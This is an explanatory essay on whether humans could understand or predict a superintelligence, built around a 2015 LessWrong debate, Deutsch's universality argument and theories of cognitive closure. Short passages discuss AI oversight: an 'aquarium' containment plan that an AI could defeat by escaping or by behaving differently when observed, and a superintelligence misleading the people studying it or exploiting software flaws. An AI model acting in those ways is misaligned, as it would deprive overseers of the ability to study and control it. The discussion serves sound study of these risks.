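# Can humans understand how a superintelligence reasons?

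## The disagreement and the words it turns on

A superintelligence is a hypothetical system that reasons far better than the best humans in nearly every domain. Philosophers, computer scientists and AI safety researchers disagree about whether people could understand how such a system reasons, and so predict what it will do. Some hold that human abstract reasoning is general, meaning that a person with enough evidence and time can follow any line of thought that any mind can follow. Others expect a much more capable mind to think in pieces too large for a person to hold in mind, so that following it would take longer than anyone has. The evidence comes from analogies, philosophical arguments, mathematical proofs, experiments with people, and experience with machines that already surpass people at some tasks. The question matters in practice because plans for controlling a powerful AI system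 usually rely on human supervisors, who need some understanding of what they supervise.

### The exchange of May 2015

Both positions appear briefly in an argument on LessWrong, a web forum about human rationality and the risks of AI. The argument began with Mark Friedenbach's *Leaving LessWrong for a more rational life* (2015), the farewell post of a member who had been running a reading group on the essays of Eliezer Yudkowsky, the forum's best-known writer. Friedenbach's general complaint was that the philosophical thinkers the forum admired reasoned by analogy and thought experiment, where a scientist or engineer would build a model and test it.

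A familiar argument holds that we would be as unable to predict a superintelligence's decisions as a chimpanzee is to predict a human's. Friedenbach called this "nonsense". He wrote that reasoning over mathematical models is in principle fully general, and that humans have come to understand every part of nature once they had enough evidence. For example, nobody can picture the eleven dimensions that appear in string theory, a branch of physics that treats particles as tiny vibrating strings, but string theorists can still work out what the equations imply. He granted that we might never acquire an intuition for how a superintelligence thinks, but thought we would still be able to reason about its behaviour "in advance".

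A commenter called calef replied that nobody seriously thinks a superintelligence would be literally impossible to understand. The worry is that understanding it could take prohibitively long. For example, probably no single person knows how to build a laptop from scratch, because the knowledge is spread among the people who write operating systems, design chips and develop transistors. Any of them can learn a part in detail while keeping only a rough summary of the rest in mind.

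calef's explanation was that the objects a person thinks with have a "characteristic size". calef could imagine five or perhaps six balls moving along separate paths, and even those tended to clump into groups. A hundred balls would have to go down on paper, one path at a time. Call this the size limit: a mind can hold only so many interacting elements at once. (Psychologists have measured something close to it, the capacity of working memory, the small store that keeps items available while a person thinks with them.) If the basic structures in a superintelligence's reasoning greatly exceed that size, a human would struggle to tease out its chain of logic, and would struggle more the more intelligent it became.

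In reply, calef allowed that there might be fundamental obstacles to building a mind with twice the human capacity, and that machine intelligence might increase gradually over millennia. calef accused Friedenbach only of naivety, for announcing that we will of course understand because we are general reasoners. calef also brought up computer proofs millions of pages long, and another commenter answered that people need to trust only a small checking program. Science News' *How to (really) trust a mathematical proof* describes one with a core of fewer than 500 lines, short enough for people to check by hand.

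Friedenbach answered that the concern might be valid but "requires evidence as it is not the default conclusion". He argued that quantum physics also defies intuition, yet physicists can solve problems in it without taking prohibitively long. He added that people who could never build a laptop still reason about how the whole machine behaves, find its faults and repair them. Another user, Sable, then asked whether the laptop example was itself reasoning by analogy. Friedenbach agreed, with some embarrassment, because he had just argued by analogy himself.

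calef had never claimed that a group of humans cannot work out complicated ideas given time, and repeated that superintelligences would be hard to predict or model because they reason about reality in a more powerful way. calef thought this "trivially true" once such machines outnumber people, but it doesn't follow from numbers alone, because a billion copies of a machine that people already understood would be no harder to understand than one copy. Friedenbach replied that humans also have whatever reasoning techniques a superintelligence has, since its builders don't have to check their work with pencil and paper. calef answered that this helps only if the techniques also let people keep the machine contained while they study it, and whether anyone could do that safely was what they disagreed about.

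So the two disagreed about how long it would take people to understand a superintelligence, and whether that understanding could come early enough to be useful. Neither defended the view that a superintelligence would be unintelligible forever.

### What counts as a superintelligence

The philosopher Nick Bostrom's late-1990s paper *How Long Before Superintelligence?* gave an early definition of a superintelligence as an intellect that far outdoes the cleverest people at almost everything, from dealing with others to making wise decisions and doing original science. His later book *Superintelligence* has a similar definition, which AISafety.info's *What is "superintelligence"?* quotes, emphasizing its breadth. Under these definitions, a machine that beats everyone at chess but can do nothing else is not a superintelligence.

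In 2015, another commenter under *Leaving LessWrong for a more rational life* suggested a charitable reading of the people who warn about AI: a superintelligence need not lie outside the scope of human science, but would have an edge because it would understand us more efficiently than we would understand it. Friedenbach objected that intelligence is not a single scale. Humans are highly adapted to social life, and a machine could speed up medical research enormously without understanding human conventions. That may be so, but Bostrom's definition includes social skills, so such a machine would not yet be a superintelligence. Friedenbach's point is a good reason to expect powerful systems that fall short of the definition, and people may well find those easier to understand.

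Bostrom defines superintelligence by performance alone, so his definition covers any physical implementation and implies nothing about the size of the pieces in which the system thinks. calef's argument therefore needs a further premise, which calef stated as an "if", that greater intelligence comes with larger pieces. A machine could also reach superhuman performance by thinking in human-sized pieces at enormous speed. A person could then follow any part of the record of its thought but never reach the end, whereas a record made of pieces too large for a person would be hard to follow from the first line.

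### Five abilities behind one word

People on both sides use "understand" to mean several different things. In a single game of chess, it could mean predicting the exact move, predicting the outcome, recognising a good plan when shown it, following an explanation, or checking a result.

Suppose a decent club player plays a chess engine that no human can beat. Before the game starts, she can predict from its record against other people that she will lose, without any insight into its calculations. Predicting its exact moves is much harder. She will foresee the recaptures and forced replies but miss the quiet moves that decide the game.

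Midway through a game, a chess engine gives up a bishop for no apparent gain. Its human opponent would never have found the move, but after studying the position for a few minutes, she sees that her king has lost its shelter and that the sacrifice is strong. She can recognise a good plan when shown it. David Manheim refers to this ability in *davidmanheim's shortform*, a later LessWrong thread that reopened the same dispute, when he remarks that one can watch the games of AlphaZero, a chess program that learned by playing against itself, and "nod along" even where the style is alien.

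A chess player may not see why an engine gave up its bishop until a coach takes her through the position after the game. Her pawn had to capture the bishop, which opened a file for the engine's rook to attack her king. She can follow this explanation even though she could not have recognised the plan's merit unaided. And when the screen shows a forced mate in three, she can, with patience, check it by trying every defence, without knowing how the engine found it.

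Chess endgame databases are a real case in which a result can be checked but not explained. Programmers compile them by exhaustive search to give the best move in every position with only a few pieces left. The essayist Gwern, in a reply to Manheim, called them "just plain inscrutable". When such a database plays out a mate in fifty, the outcome is certain and a second program can check it. But any human sense of understanding the moves is largely illusory, because they depend on the whole tree of possible continuations and not on a compact idea such as a knight fork.

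This is not necessarily a human failing. Gwern guessed that no mind could understand such a sequence, any more than it could say why the billionth digit of pi is what it is. If the sequence is a brute fact of that kind, it doesn't show a gap between humans and a superintelligence, because a gap requires something that the superintelligence understands and we do not. Manheim added that exhaustive search is a poor model of intelligence, since even a machine could not search exhaustively in domains with far more possible actions than chess. Another participant wondered whether an elegant account of these endgames does exist and present AI is not good enough at explaining to write the textbook, which nobody in the thread could rule out.

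Chess makes the supervisor's position look better than it is, because the rules fix what counts as a move. In practice, as Gwern pointed out, chess is run by particular programs, and an opponent might win by triggering a software fault before the other side has touched a piece. The club player would then have correctly predicted that she would lose, but her idea of how it would happen would be useless.

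### Three claims that need different evidence

The pessimistic position contains three claims, and a person can hold any one of them without the others.

1. Understanding is impossible in principle. Some of a superintelligence's reasoning would stay beyond every human, whatever the time, teaching and tools.
2. Understanding is too slow in practice. Humans could follow the reasoning, but only after the answer had stopped mattering.
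3. Understanding is unavailable in advance. Humans could follow the reasoning once they saw it, but could not foresee it.

The impossibility claim concerns whether humans could follow an explanation if every practical limit were removed. Philosophical arguments about which concepts a mind can form are relevant to it, as are mathematical results about what a reasoner can compute with unlimited time and memory. Experiments can do little to settle it, because someone who fails to learn something in an afternoon, or even in a whole career, has not shown that humans cannot learn it. The successes of science are weak evidence against it, because a list of what people have understood could hardly include anything they cannot. In Manheim's thread, one participant placed the burden of proof on whoever asserts that human minds can reach "all heights of creation", and asked whether we are past some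 specific threshold. That is a fair demand to make of Friedenbach, who used the phrase "fully general", but it doesn't affect calef's position, which never relied on the impossibility claim.

Friedenbach was right to ask for evidence on whether human understanding is too slow, because the answer depends on how long people need and how long they have before the machine's decision takes effect. Laboratory measurements of memory bear on how long people need, at least if the machine's steps are larger than ours. More direct evidence comes from attempts to teach people what a machine has learned, and from the time experts have taken to make sense of a machine's results. How quickly people can check a result also matters, since a supervisor who can verify an answer in an hour may not care that a full explanation would take ten years.

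The claim about advance understanding is about predicting either a machine's exact move or the outcome. Formal arguments about predicting a smarter agent apply to it directly, as does any record of people forecasting what capable machines will do. Success at understanding a machine afterwards is very weak evidence of whether people can predict it. A participant in Manheim's thread argued that perhaps you could explain a nuclear bomb to a person from the sixteenth century, but that would not matter for predicting a war between sixteenth-century Britain and the present-day United States. (Another participant doubted that you could explain the bomb, since the average person at the time could not read.) Recognising a good plan does not require predicting it, but it protects a supervisor only if the machine shows the plan before carrying it out.

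Friedenbach's argument shifts between these claims. He concluded that we can reason about a superintelligence "in advance", but he supported this by claiming that science has understood everything "once a sufficient amount of evidence is available". Evidence about how a machine behaves normally becomes available only after it has started acting. To address this, he endorsed Sable's proposal to build the machine in an "aquarium", a closed network without internet access or any means of acting on the world, and watch what it does there before deciding anything else. Friedenbach wanted to begin with programs of limited ability and use what he learned from them to design safeguards for larger ones. The plan would let people observe the machine's behavior instead of having to predict it, provided that the machine behaves in the aquarium as it would outside and cannot escape.

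## What the analogies show: chimpanzees, string theory and the laptop

Nobody in 2015 had a superintelligence to study, so both sides argued by analogy to things that did exist. Friedenbach objected to this habit in *Leaving LessWrong for a more rational life* because an analogy comes with no account of when it carries over to a new case. That objection is reasonable, and it also applies to his own comparisons with physics.

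### Chimpanzees

The chimpanzee argument has two premises. The first is that a chimpanzee cannot predict what a human will decide, and the second is that a superintelligence would be to us roughly what we are to a chimpanzee. Friedenbach asked in an aside how anyone knew the first premise was true, and whether anyone had asked a chimpanzee.

It is too strong to say that chimpanzees cannot predict what humans do. In *Uniquely human intelligence arose from expanded information capacity*, Cantlon and Piantadosi review experiments in which apes and other animals reason about what another individual wants, sees or is about to do. Their reasoning is shallow and based on concrete features of the scene, and they do badly with hidden states such as ignorance or deception. So a chimpanzee may well foresee that a keeper carrying a bucket is about to feed it, but have no idea why the same keeper is filling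 in a form. If the analogy with chimpanzees holds, we should expect to predict some of what a superintelligence does, probably the parts that resemble what we do ourselves.

The second premise requires the gap above us to resemble the gap below us, and psychologists disagree about what the gap below us consists of. Charles Darwin held in 1871 that human and animal minds differ in degree and not in kind. *Darwin's mistake* (Penn, Holyoak and Povinelli, 2008) argues that he was wrong and that the break lies in systematic, higher-order reasoning about relations. A simple case is seeing that a dog is to a doghouse as a bird is to a birdhouse. If the paper is right, Friedenbach's case is somewhat stronger, because perhaps our ancestors crossed a line into general symbolic reasoning and there is no further line for a machine to cross. But the fact that there has been only one break so far is not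 a strong reason to rule out another.

Other psychologists doubted that there is a break between human and animal minds. The commentary *Explaining human cognitive autapomorphies* (2008) argued that the apparent gap exists because all our closest relatives have died out, and called it premature to attribute every difference to one trait. In *On possible discontinuities between human and nonhuman minds*, Wasserman (2008) suggested that animals might show more relational thought if people first gave them the experiences that prepare children for it.

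Cantlon and Piantadosi think humans differ from apes only in how much information their brains can store and pass around, but that this difference of degree produces differences in kind. The differences of degree are large. In one task, the subject finds food by picking the odd one out of three wooden objects. Monkeys needed 3,508 trials to get it right 90% of the time, chimpanzees 2,208, children aged three to five 203, and six-year-olds 96. In the card game where players turn over pairs to find matches, chimpanzees keep track of fewer than four cards and people twelve.

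This can produce a difference in kind because some patterns only appear above a certain length. The repetition of AB only becomes visible at ABAB, so a learner whose memory holds three items will never find it, however clever it is in other ways. Cantlon and Piantadosi checked this with a computer model that searches for the shortest rule that produces a given sequence. For very short sequences, there was generally no rule shorter than the sequence itself, so even an ideal learner could only memorise them. Rules worth learning appeared once the memory held more than four or five items.

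This helps calef's case for a size limit. If a somewhat larger memory made grammar and analogy possible for our ancestors, a much larger one might make possible something that we miss entirely. Cantlon and Piantadosi also think that some rules and patterns are too long or complex for humans to comprehend. But humans have already passed the threshold in their model, and nothing in the model suggests a higher one.

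The model also describes a learner without a notebook. Apes usually fail at judging relations between relations, but chimpanzees that have learned tokens for "same" and "different" do much better. A token lets them treat a complicated relation as a single thing. Human language and mathematics do this repeatedly, with symbols that stand for whole groups of symbols. People also inherit most of their symbols. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich, in Harvard Magazine's *What Makes Humans Smart?* (2023), argues that human brilliance comes from sharing information within communities and across generations. If he is right, the chimpanzee comparison is between an animal with little inherited knowledge and a person with thousands of years of other people's notes. This evidence suggests that language and mathematics gave people new kinds of abilities, even if the brain itself changed only in degree.

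That weakens the comparison but does not refute it. We already have writing and mathematics, so merely having them would not give a machine an advantage over us, although it might use them far better. A plainer difference is that chimpanzees did not build us and never had a record of our thoughts to look through.

### String theory

Symbols give physicists the same kind of help they gave the chimpanzees, but on a far greater scale. The five versions of string theory each have ten dimensions, and a related theory, M-theory, has eleven. Even in eleven dimensions, finding a distance takes only school mathematics.

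Take two points on a flat sheet, one of them 3 units east and 4 units north of the other. By Pythagoras' theorem, the distance between them is the square root of 3² + 4², which is 5. If the second point is also some height above the sheet, that direction is at right angles to the other two, so its square simply goes into the sum. The same step works for every further direction at right angles to the rest, and for eleven of them the distance is

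d = √(x₁² + x₂² + … + x₁₁²)

where each x is the difference between the points in one direction. Suppose the points differ by 1 in eight of the directions, by 2 in another two, and by 3 in the last. The squares add up to 8 + 8 + 9 = 25, so the points are 5 units apart. Nobody had to imagine anything, and at no stage did the person calculating need more in mind than a running total and the next number.

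This is a real answer to calef, since it shows people reasoning correctly about something they cannot hold in mind. It works because each direction contributes separately. If the directions were not at right angles, the sum would need up to 55 more terms, one for each pair. That would be tedious but still manageable on paper, because someone has already found the formula.

The distances that string theorists care about are harder to calculate. Six of the ten dimensions have to be curled up very small, usually in curved shapes called Calabi–Yau manifolds, and in a curved space the rule for measuring distance changes from place to place. Jejjala and Mayorga Peña (2026), in *Machine Learning for Calabi–Yau Geometry and Heterotic Compactification*, explain that a theorem guarantees that a suitable rule exists, but that the geometry is difficult to compute analytically. Physicists therefore approximate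 it numerically, and the review surveys neural networks that do this. Friedenbach's example of the power of human abstract reasoning now relies partly on machine learning.

String theory also differs from a superintelligence's reasoning in that humans made it, in notation they could already use, and its rules are compact. It has an enormous number of solutions, but these come from combining a small set of ingredients in different ways, and according to *TASI Lectures on the Cosmological Constant* (2007) it would be wrong to count each solution as a separate theory. A superintelligence's reasoning might have no such short description, or none that we could find.

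The other difficulty is that physicists know the theory's rules but have not worked out what follows from them. In the mid-1990s, it seemed that string theory might give a unique account of nature (*Dark energy from string theory*, 2026). It has no adjustable constants, so particle masses and the strengths of forces should follow from the shape of the curled-up dimensions. But these dimensions can take a great many shapes, and the fields running through each shape can be set in many ways. One well-known estimate for a single version of the theory was 10⁵⁰⁰ solutions. In *The F-theory geometry with most flux vacua*, Taylor and Wang (2015) estimated that one shape alone gives 10²⁷²⁰⁰⁰, a 1 followed by 272,000 zeros. They called this a very rough approximation, and a different assumption about which solutions are allowed gave them 10²²⁴⁰⁰⁰.

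Nobody has yet identified our world in this collection. Li (2026), in *Applications of Flux Compactifications in F-Theory*, writes that after decades of research it is still too difficult to construct a solution that matches all the details of known particle physics. Many string theorists now study which features are common among the solutions instead of looking for the right one.

Friedenbach hoped to reason about a superintelligence "in advance", but someone with a complete listing of a machine's program could be in the physicists' position, able to explain every rule but unable to predict what the machine will do next week. Unlike string theorists, who have almost no experiments to guide them, the supervisor would have one machine to study and could watch it run, but that would no longer be reasoning in advance.

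### Quantum mechanics

Quantum mechanics is a better example for Friedenbach because physicists have both its rules and its predictions. The theory describes particles that behave like waves, which makes no intuitive sense, yet students learn to solve problems with it in a few years. This counts against any argument that understanding would take too long simply because our intuitions fail.

The predictions are also extremely accurate. Jejjala and Mayorga Peña give the example of the electron's magnetism, which theorists calculate by adding up Feynman diagrams, drawings that each stand for one term in a long sum. One level of precision alone requires 12,672 of them. Combined with a measurement from 2023, the calculation gives a value for a basic constant of nature that matches the first nine digits of the value from a quite different experiment on rubidium atoms. A trained physicist can understand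 any one diagram, but nobody holds 12,672 of them in mind. Physicists trust the total because the same method applies to every diagram and the answer matches experiment.

The few years a student needs to learn quantum mechanics are a misleading guide to how long people would take to understand a superintelligence. Students have teachers and textbooks, but the physicists who worked out the theory had neither and took about a quarter of a century, from Max Planck's work in 1900 to the mid-1920s. The first people to study a superintelligence would be in the same position as those physicists, unless the machine could teach them and they had reason to trust what it taught.

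Physicists also benefited from the stability of atoms. A hydrogen atom behaves the same way in every laboratory, and its behaviour doesn't change when physicists publish their findings. A superintelligence could go on learning during a quarter of a century of study. If it also had reasons to mislead the people studying it, their experiments would be less reliable than experiments on atoms. Quantum mechanics shows that people can master something very unintuitive when it is stable and has compact rules, but people disagree about whether a superintelligence would be like that.

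### The laptop

calef's point that no single person could build a laptop and Friedenbach's that people repair them anyway are both true. They fit together easily, because a group can understand something that none of its members understands in full.

The laptop example supports the size limit less than calef seems to have thought. The total knowledge behind a laptop is too large for one person, but each piece of it must fit into some engineer's head, or the engineers could not have designed the laptop. The hundred moving balls are closer to what calef was worried about, because the difficulty there is holding many things in mind at once.

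The laptop comparison also has a weakness, which hurts Friedenbach's argument more than calef's. A programmer can write software for a laptop without knowing how a transistor works, because the chip's designers made sure that certain instructions would have certain effects. Its designers had to share the work among many people with limited memories, so they made the laptop modular, meaning that it splits into parts with few links between them. A machine that does all its own thinking doesn't need to divide the work this way. Its reasoning could still be modular for other reasons, such as ease of learning. But if the parts of its reasoning made sense only together, adding more people to the team trying to understand it would not help much.

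Dividing knowledge among people has drawbacks even where it does split into parts. The economist Benjamin Jones measured these among inventors in *The Burden of Knowledge and the 'Death of the Renaissance Man'* (2008). Inventors are born knowing almost nothing and learn at a limited rate, so as knowledge accumulates they must either study for longer or specialise more narrowly and work in teams. Jones's example is the first microprocessor. Ted Hoff and Stan Mazor had the idea for its architecture but did not know how to turn it into a working chip, and probably only one person in the world, Federico Faggin, knew how.

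Jones used American patent records from 1975 to 1999, about 2.1 million patents, and found the ages of some 55,000 inventors by looking them up on a website of birthdays. All three of his measures moved in the direction he expected:

- The average age at first invention rose by 0.66 years per decade.
- The average team grew from 1.73 inventors per patent to 2.33, a rise of 35%.
- The chance that an inventor working alone would change fields between one patent and the next fell by about 6% per decade.

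He then compared fields, measuring the depth of knowledge in each by the number of earlier patents that an invention built on, directly or indirectly. Deeper fields had larger teams and narrower specialists. Drug patents had 2.91 inventors on average, and amusement device patents had 1.41. But the age at first invention was about 29 in almost every field, so inventors in deeper fields do not seem to train for much longer than others. They learn a narrower area and rely on colleagues for the rest.

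The figures on age call for some caution because Jones found birthdays for only about a quarter of the inventors he looked up, and they were not a random sample. He also counted only people who first appeared in the records between the ages of 25 and 35, which could hide some differences, although he got similar results with other age ranges. The trends in team size and specialisation do not depend on the birthdays, and they hold across most kinds of technology.

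Jones's results show that the burden of knowledge is real but has grown slowly so far. At 0.66 years per decade, a century of progress would add less than seven years to an inventor's training. But that rate comes from a period when people produced all the new knowledge, at a human pace. If a machine did a century's worth of research in a year, its supervisors would need the extra training at once. They would probably respond as Jones's inventors did, by specialising more and depending more on each other. That can work as long as the new knowledge can be divided into parts small enough for one person to learn.

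People may not fully understand even the laptops they have. One commenter in the 2015 thread found it baffling that anyone expects us to reason safely about a general AI when nobody has produced a consumer operating system free of crashes and remote exploits (flaws that let an outsider take control over a network). If humans naturally understood the complex things they make, the commenter argued, such systems would exist by now. Perhaps humans can understand them with enough time and effort, but then someone ought to make that effort before building the AI.

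Another commenter answered that a flawed operating system does not do arbitrary things unless someone deliberately exploits the flaw. If Windows were a guide to AI, we should expect AI systems to stop working at bad moments, and to turn hostile only if somebody programmed them to.

This is a fair point about hostility, but the first commenter was talking about understanding. Programmers write operating systems in languages designed for people to read, other programmers review them, and serious flaws still get through. These flaws are states of the machine that its makers never thought about. They usually do little harm until a clever attacker looks for them, but a superintelligence would be very good at looking, and the answer depends on it having no wish to. The example supports a fairly modest conclusion, that people can use and repair a system for decades without being able to say everything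 it might do, and for most laptops that level of understanding is good enough.

### Analogy or example

Friedenbach accepted too quickly that he and calef had both reasoned by analogy. One commenter distinguished an analogy, which is part of an argument, from an example, which only illustrates one made separately. calef's point about prohibitive time didn't rely on the laptop, so the laptop was an example. The real analogy in calef's comment was between human working memory, a computer's memory and a "size in mindspace", and nothing else in the comment supported it.

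A second commenter thought the laptop was a counterexample as well as an illustration, since a single exception refutes a universal claim. That logic is correct, and the laptop does refute the claim that any one person can know everything about any machine people build. But Friedenbach's claim was about humanity as a whole, which understands laptops well enough to make them.

Most of the comparisons in this dispute are resemblances rather than counterexamples, so the question is how much weight to give them. A reply to *Leaving LessWrong for a more rational life* treated an analogy as a weak reference class, a group of loosely similar cases that gives a rough first estimate of what to expect. The same reply pointed out that Friedenbach used an analogy himself when he argued that people should study AI by experiment because that approach had worked for asteroid impacts. He used another when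 he claimed that we will reason about a superintelligence "just like string theorists" reason about eleven dimensions.

Friedenbach then narrowed his complaint to the use of thought experiments as evidence. He didn't object to comparing similar things to form a concept. He said that if a thought experiment makes you doubt a belief, you should test the belief and change your mind only when the results are in. Another commenter disagreed, arguing that choosing one hypothesis to test already means judging it more likely than the many you ignore. On this view, a person with good judgement would still change their mind after an analogy, but much less than after an experiment.

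The commenter seems to be right about that, but the two positions lead to nearly the same recommendations in practice. calef's remark about imagining five or six moving balls is some evidence for a size limit, and a psychologist can test it in an afternoon with volunteers and a screen.

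## Philosophical arguments for and against limits on human understanding

Friedenbach asserted that human reasoning is fully general but did not argue for it at length. The physicist David Deutsch did so in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011). He thinks humans are what he calls universal explainers, beings that can understand anything that can be explained. Several philosophers have argued instead that some truths require concepts no human mind can form. Most of this debate is about whether understanding would be impossible in principle, but Deutsch also makes some concessions about time.

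### Deutsch's argument from hardware

In the interview *David Deutsch*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked Deutsch why he expects AIs to be no more fundamentally intelligent than humans. Deutsch gave one argument about hardware and one about software.

The hardware argument starts from a 1936 result by the mathematician Alan Turing. He described simple machines that read and write symbols on a tape by following a table of rules, and showed that one such machine can do the work of all the others. It takes another machine's table as part of its input, then repeatedly looks up which rule applies and carries it out. Computer scientists call such a machine universal. A person with a pencil and enough paper can also look up rules and carry them out, so in principle a person could run any program that a superintelligence runs.

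Deutsch concludes that brains differ from other computers only in speed and memory. He adds that humans can extend both, because if somebody builds a computer that thinks faster than a brain, people can use the same technology to think faster too.

Critics on web forums have objected that a universal machine needs unlimited memory, which no brain has. Every real computer has too little memory for some programs. Deutsch accepts this. He told Patel that nobody could solve, within the age of the universe, certain versions of the travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest route through a list of cities. But he argues that a shortage of time or memory differs from an inability to compute, and that people who confuse the two misunderstand universality.

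That distinction is sound, but calef's worry was always about time and memory. A person who carried out one rule per second would need nearly 32 years to reproduce one second of work by a machine that carries out a billion rules per second. The hardware argument is therefore a good reply to the claim that a superintelligence could run programs that humans can't run at all, but it doesn't address the objection that humans would take too long.

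The hardware argument also applies to apes. Deutsch guesses that an ape's brain could run a human mind if someone made intricate changes to its neurons. An unmodified ape still can't follow quantum mechanics, so a universal brain is not enough for understanding, which on this view depends on the software. One forum participant who agrees with Deutsch about humans made much the same point about ants, whose brains are probably universal computers too.

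### From computing to explaining

Deutsch's main opponent on software is the astronomer Martin Rees. He thinks some beings might grasp concepts as far beyond us as quantum mechanics is beyond apes. In his view, no amount of extra memory or speed would let us grasp them too, because those beings' brains are adapted to the concepts and ours are not.

Deutsch replies that a specialised part of a brain can only be another computer. Suppose that some people have a brain region for mathematical insight that others were born without. The region affects the rest of the brain by sending electrical signals and adjusting chemical levels. An artificial device could calculate which signals to send and which chemicals to adjust. Surgeons could fit this device to the people who lack the region, giving them the same insight.

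If everything the brain does is computation, this is a strong argument that people who are willing to change their brains could eventually grasp any concept. But even if the argument is right, some concepts might be beyond them until they make those changes. Somebody also has to design the device, and might need the missing concept to do so. One forum commenter accepted that a slowly augmented version of himself could come to understand anything, but doubted that this later self could explain it to him as he is now.

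Deutsch says people could use a faster computer's technology to speed up their own thinking, but the faster computer would have to exist first. If that computer were the dangerous machine, its first supervisors would still think at ordinary human speed.

Deutsch also needs a reason to think that a being able to compute anything can explain anything. *The Beginning of Infinity* asserts that there is only one type of person, the universal explainer. A sympathetic essay, *David Deutsch Eats Rationalism*, derives this from the Church–Turing thesis, the claim that a Turing machine can carry out any step-by-step procedure. But that thesis is about running a program someone has already supplied. Explaining a new phenomenon requires coming up with the explanation, and the thesis doesn't imply that human brains contain a method for coming up with every explanation.

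A forum critic of Deutsch used number systems to illustrate how a system can be universal for one kind of thing but useless for another. Our numerals are universal in the sense that they can express any whole number, but they can't express a half until someone adds a notation for fractions. Deutsch could fairly answer that people did add fractions, and that inventing new notation is what universal explainers do. This is some evidence that people can extend their own thinking, although it doesn't show whether that process ever stops.

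Deutsch holds that all interesting problems are soluble. When Patel asked what could falsify this view, Deutsch said that no experiment could, because it is a philosophical theory. He argues that claims of insolubility are bad explanations, since anyone can make them about any problem, much as anyone can claim that a humanoid robot replaced Patel a minute ago and is now reciting prepared lines. Deutsch wants an account of why a problem is insoluble before he takes the claim seriously.

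Mathematicians have proved that certain questions are undecidable, meaning that no procedure can settle them. Deutsch considered what would happen if the laws of physics contained an undecidable function. He said physicists would write it as f(x) and study its properties, although they could not calculate its values. This would limit their predictions but not their understanding.

This reply matters for the 2015 dispute because Friedenbach wanted to reason about a superintelligence in advance. Deutsch's claim of universality is about explanation, and he accepts that our ability to predict is very limited. Someone could fully accept his argument and still expect a superintelligence to keep surprising us.

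### Is explanation all or nothing?

Patel's best objections concerned creatures that seem to explain things a little. He described a cat that jumps from a countertop at a door handle to open the door. It has never seen another cat do this, so it seems to have guessed how the handle works and tested the guess. If a cat can have limited creativity, humans might have a less limited form and still fall short of something else.

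Deutsch answered that the cat is running a very sophisticated inherited program. A wolf chasing a rabbit also meets a pattern of trees that no wolf has seen before, and its genes equip it to deal with any such pattern. He reserves creativity for activities such as telling a story, which he compares to forming an explanation. This may be right about cats, but it makes his theory hard to test, because he can attribute any animal's solution to a new problem to its inherited program.

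Differences between people are harder for Deutsch to explain. Patel cited a survey that put 21–24% of American adults at the lowest level of literacy, where people struggle to find the expiry date on a driving licence. He asked whether such people could explain quantum computing. Deutsch said they could, unless they had brain damage. He attributed low literacy in so large a group to the ideas people have acquired rather than their brains, and he thought they could learn if they came to want to and took on the surrounding culture of logic and mathematics. Patel replied that identical twins raised in different families get very similar IQ scores, which suggests that inheritance matters. Deutsch suggested that the twins might share some unidentified trait that leads adults to treat them alike.

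An unidentified trait is a weak answer by Deutsch's own standards, since one could use it to explain away almost any correlation. Even if he is right that the obstacle is software, a person may never overcome it. His own example is a friend who would like to speak Mandarin but never will, because he doesn't want it enough to do the work. A supervisor who would need twenty years of re-education to understand a machine is in much the same position as one whose brain isn't capable of it.

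In a forum debate about whether humans are universal learners, one participant questioned the claim that universality is all-or-nothing by asking whether a person with an IQ of 70 has it, then 80, then 90. If there is a sharp threshold, defenders of the claim should be able to say roughly where it is and why ten more points only save time. If universality comes gradually, some mind might have more of it than the cleverest human. Deutsch avoids this problem by holding that everyone without brain damage is already above the threshold, but his position then depends heavily on his account of the literacy figures.

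### Pen and paper

One participant in the same forum debate offered a simpler defence of human generality. They granted that some concepts are too large for human working memory, but thought that people can overcome this with pen and paper or a laptop, and that a motivated person with enough time could then grasp anything. In a similar passage in his book, Deutsch quotes Einstein's remark that he and his pencil were cleverer than he was alone.

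Others replied that a person can work through a calculation without understanding it. The philosopher John Searle popularized this point with a thought experiment about a man in a room who knows no Chinese but answers messages in Chinese by following a rulebook. One participant thought that with an endless notebook and unlimited time he could probably compute a value of the Ackermann function, which grows so fast that small inputs give numbers far too long to write out, but that he would have nothing to say about the result. He added that people understand many things they have never computed.

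Another commenter imagined teaching his younger self, as a small child, how group theory is used in semiconductor physics. The child could learn to manipulate the symbols, since each step is easy. But he would not know why he was doing it, and he could not work out a step he had forgotten.

The pencil helped Einstein because he could reread what he had written and remember the important part. Paper therefore gets around the size limit when a long piece of work has a short summary that a person can use. Physics has many such summaries. The string theory comparison left open whether a superintelligence's reasoning would have them too, and unlimited paper doesn't help answer that question.

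A commenter in a different thread had experienced the size limit himself after a stroke damaged his working memory. Until it recovered, he could solve simple problems but lost track when he had to follow a second level of indirection (a reference to something that itself refers to something else). A modest loss of memory seemed to cause a much larger loss of ability. He took this as the strongest argument against Deutsch. In his view, humans might in theory build causal models of any complexity, but an unaided human can in practice build only fairly simple ones, so a mind with more memory could be far more capable.

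His recovery also supports the defenders of pen and paper. About two weeks in, he reinvented the idea of making a list and suddenly felt much cleverer. This is only one man's recollection of his own illness, but it fits both sides of the argument fairly well. Losing a little memory can leave a person unable to solve ordinary problems, and a very simple aid can make many of them solvable again.

### Cognitive closure

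Deutsch asked for an explanation of why anything should be beyond human understanding, and some philosophers have tried to give one. They argue for cognitive closure, which means that a mind cannot form the concepts needed to understand a given truth. Vlerick (2014) sets out three versions of this argument and then criticises them in *Biological constraints do not entail cognitive closure*.

Jerry Fodor argued that anything that thinks must have some built-in structure, because unstructured objects such as bricks don't have beliefs. This structure limits which beliefs a mind can hold, so some truths probably lie outside those limits. Fodor also held that every basic concept is innate, even *proton*, and that people form new concepts only by combining the ones they were born with. He saw no guarantee that these innate concepts are enough for a true science.

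Noam Chomsky is known for the theory that children are born with a universal grammar, which lets them learn any human language but not every possible language. He suggested that humans similarly have an inborn faculty for doing science, with its own scope and limits. He called the questions within its scope *problems*, which we might solve, and the rest *mysteries*, which we never will. An alien scientist with a different faculty could find our mysteries easy.

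Unlike Fodor and Chomsky, Colin McGinn claimed to know which truths are out of reach, including those about free will, the self, and how a brain produces consciousness. He thinks these problems have ordinary scientific answers that our minds can't reach. He argues that this is because people understand things by breaking them into basic elements and finding the rules by which the elements combine. This works for physics and grammar, but consciousness doesn't seem to be built out of brain parts in this way.

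If McGinn were right about how people think, a superintelligence whose reasoning did not split into parts would be impossible for us to follow, not just tedious. But he based his conjecture on a quick look at a few sciences, and Vlerick notes that economics, epidemiology and climate science, which rely on statistics, don't seem to fit it.

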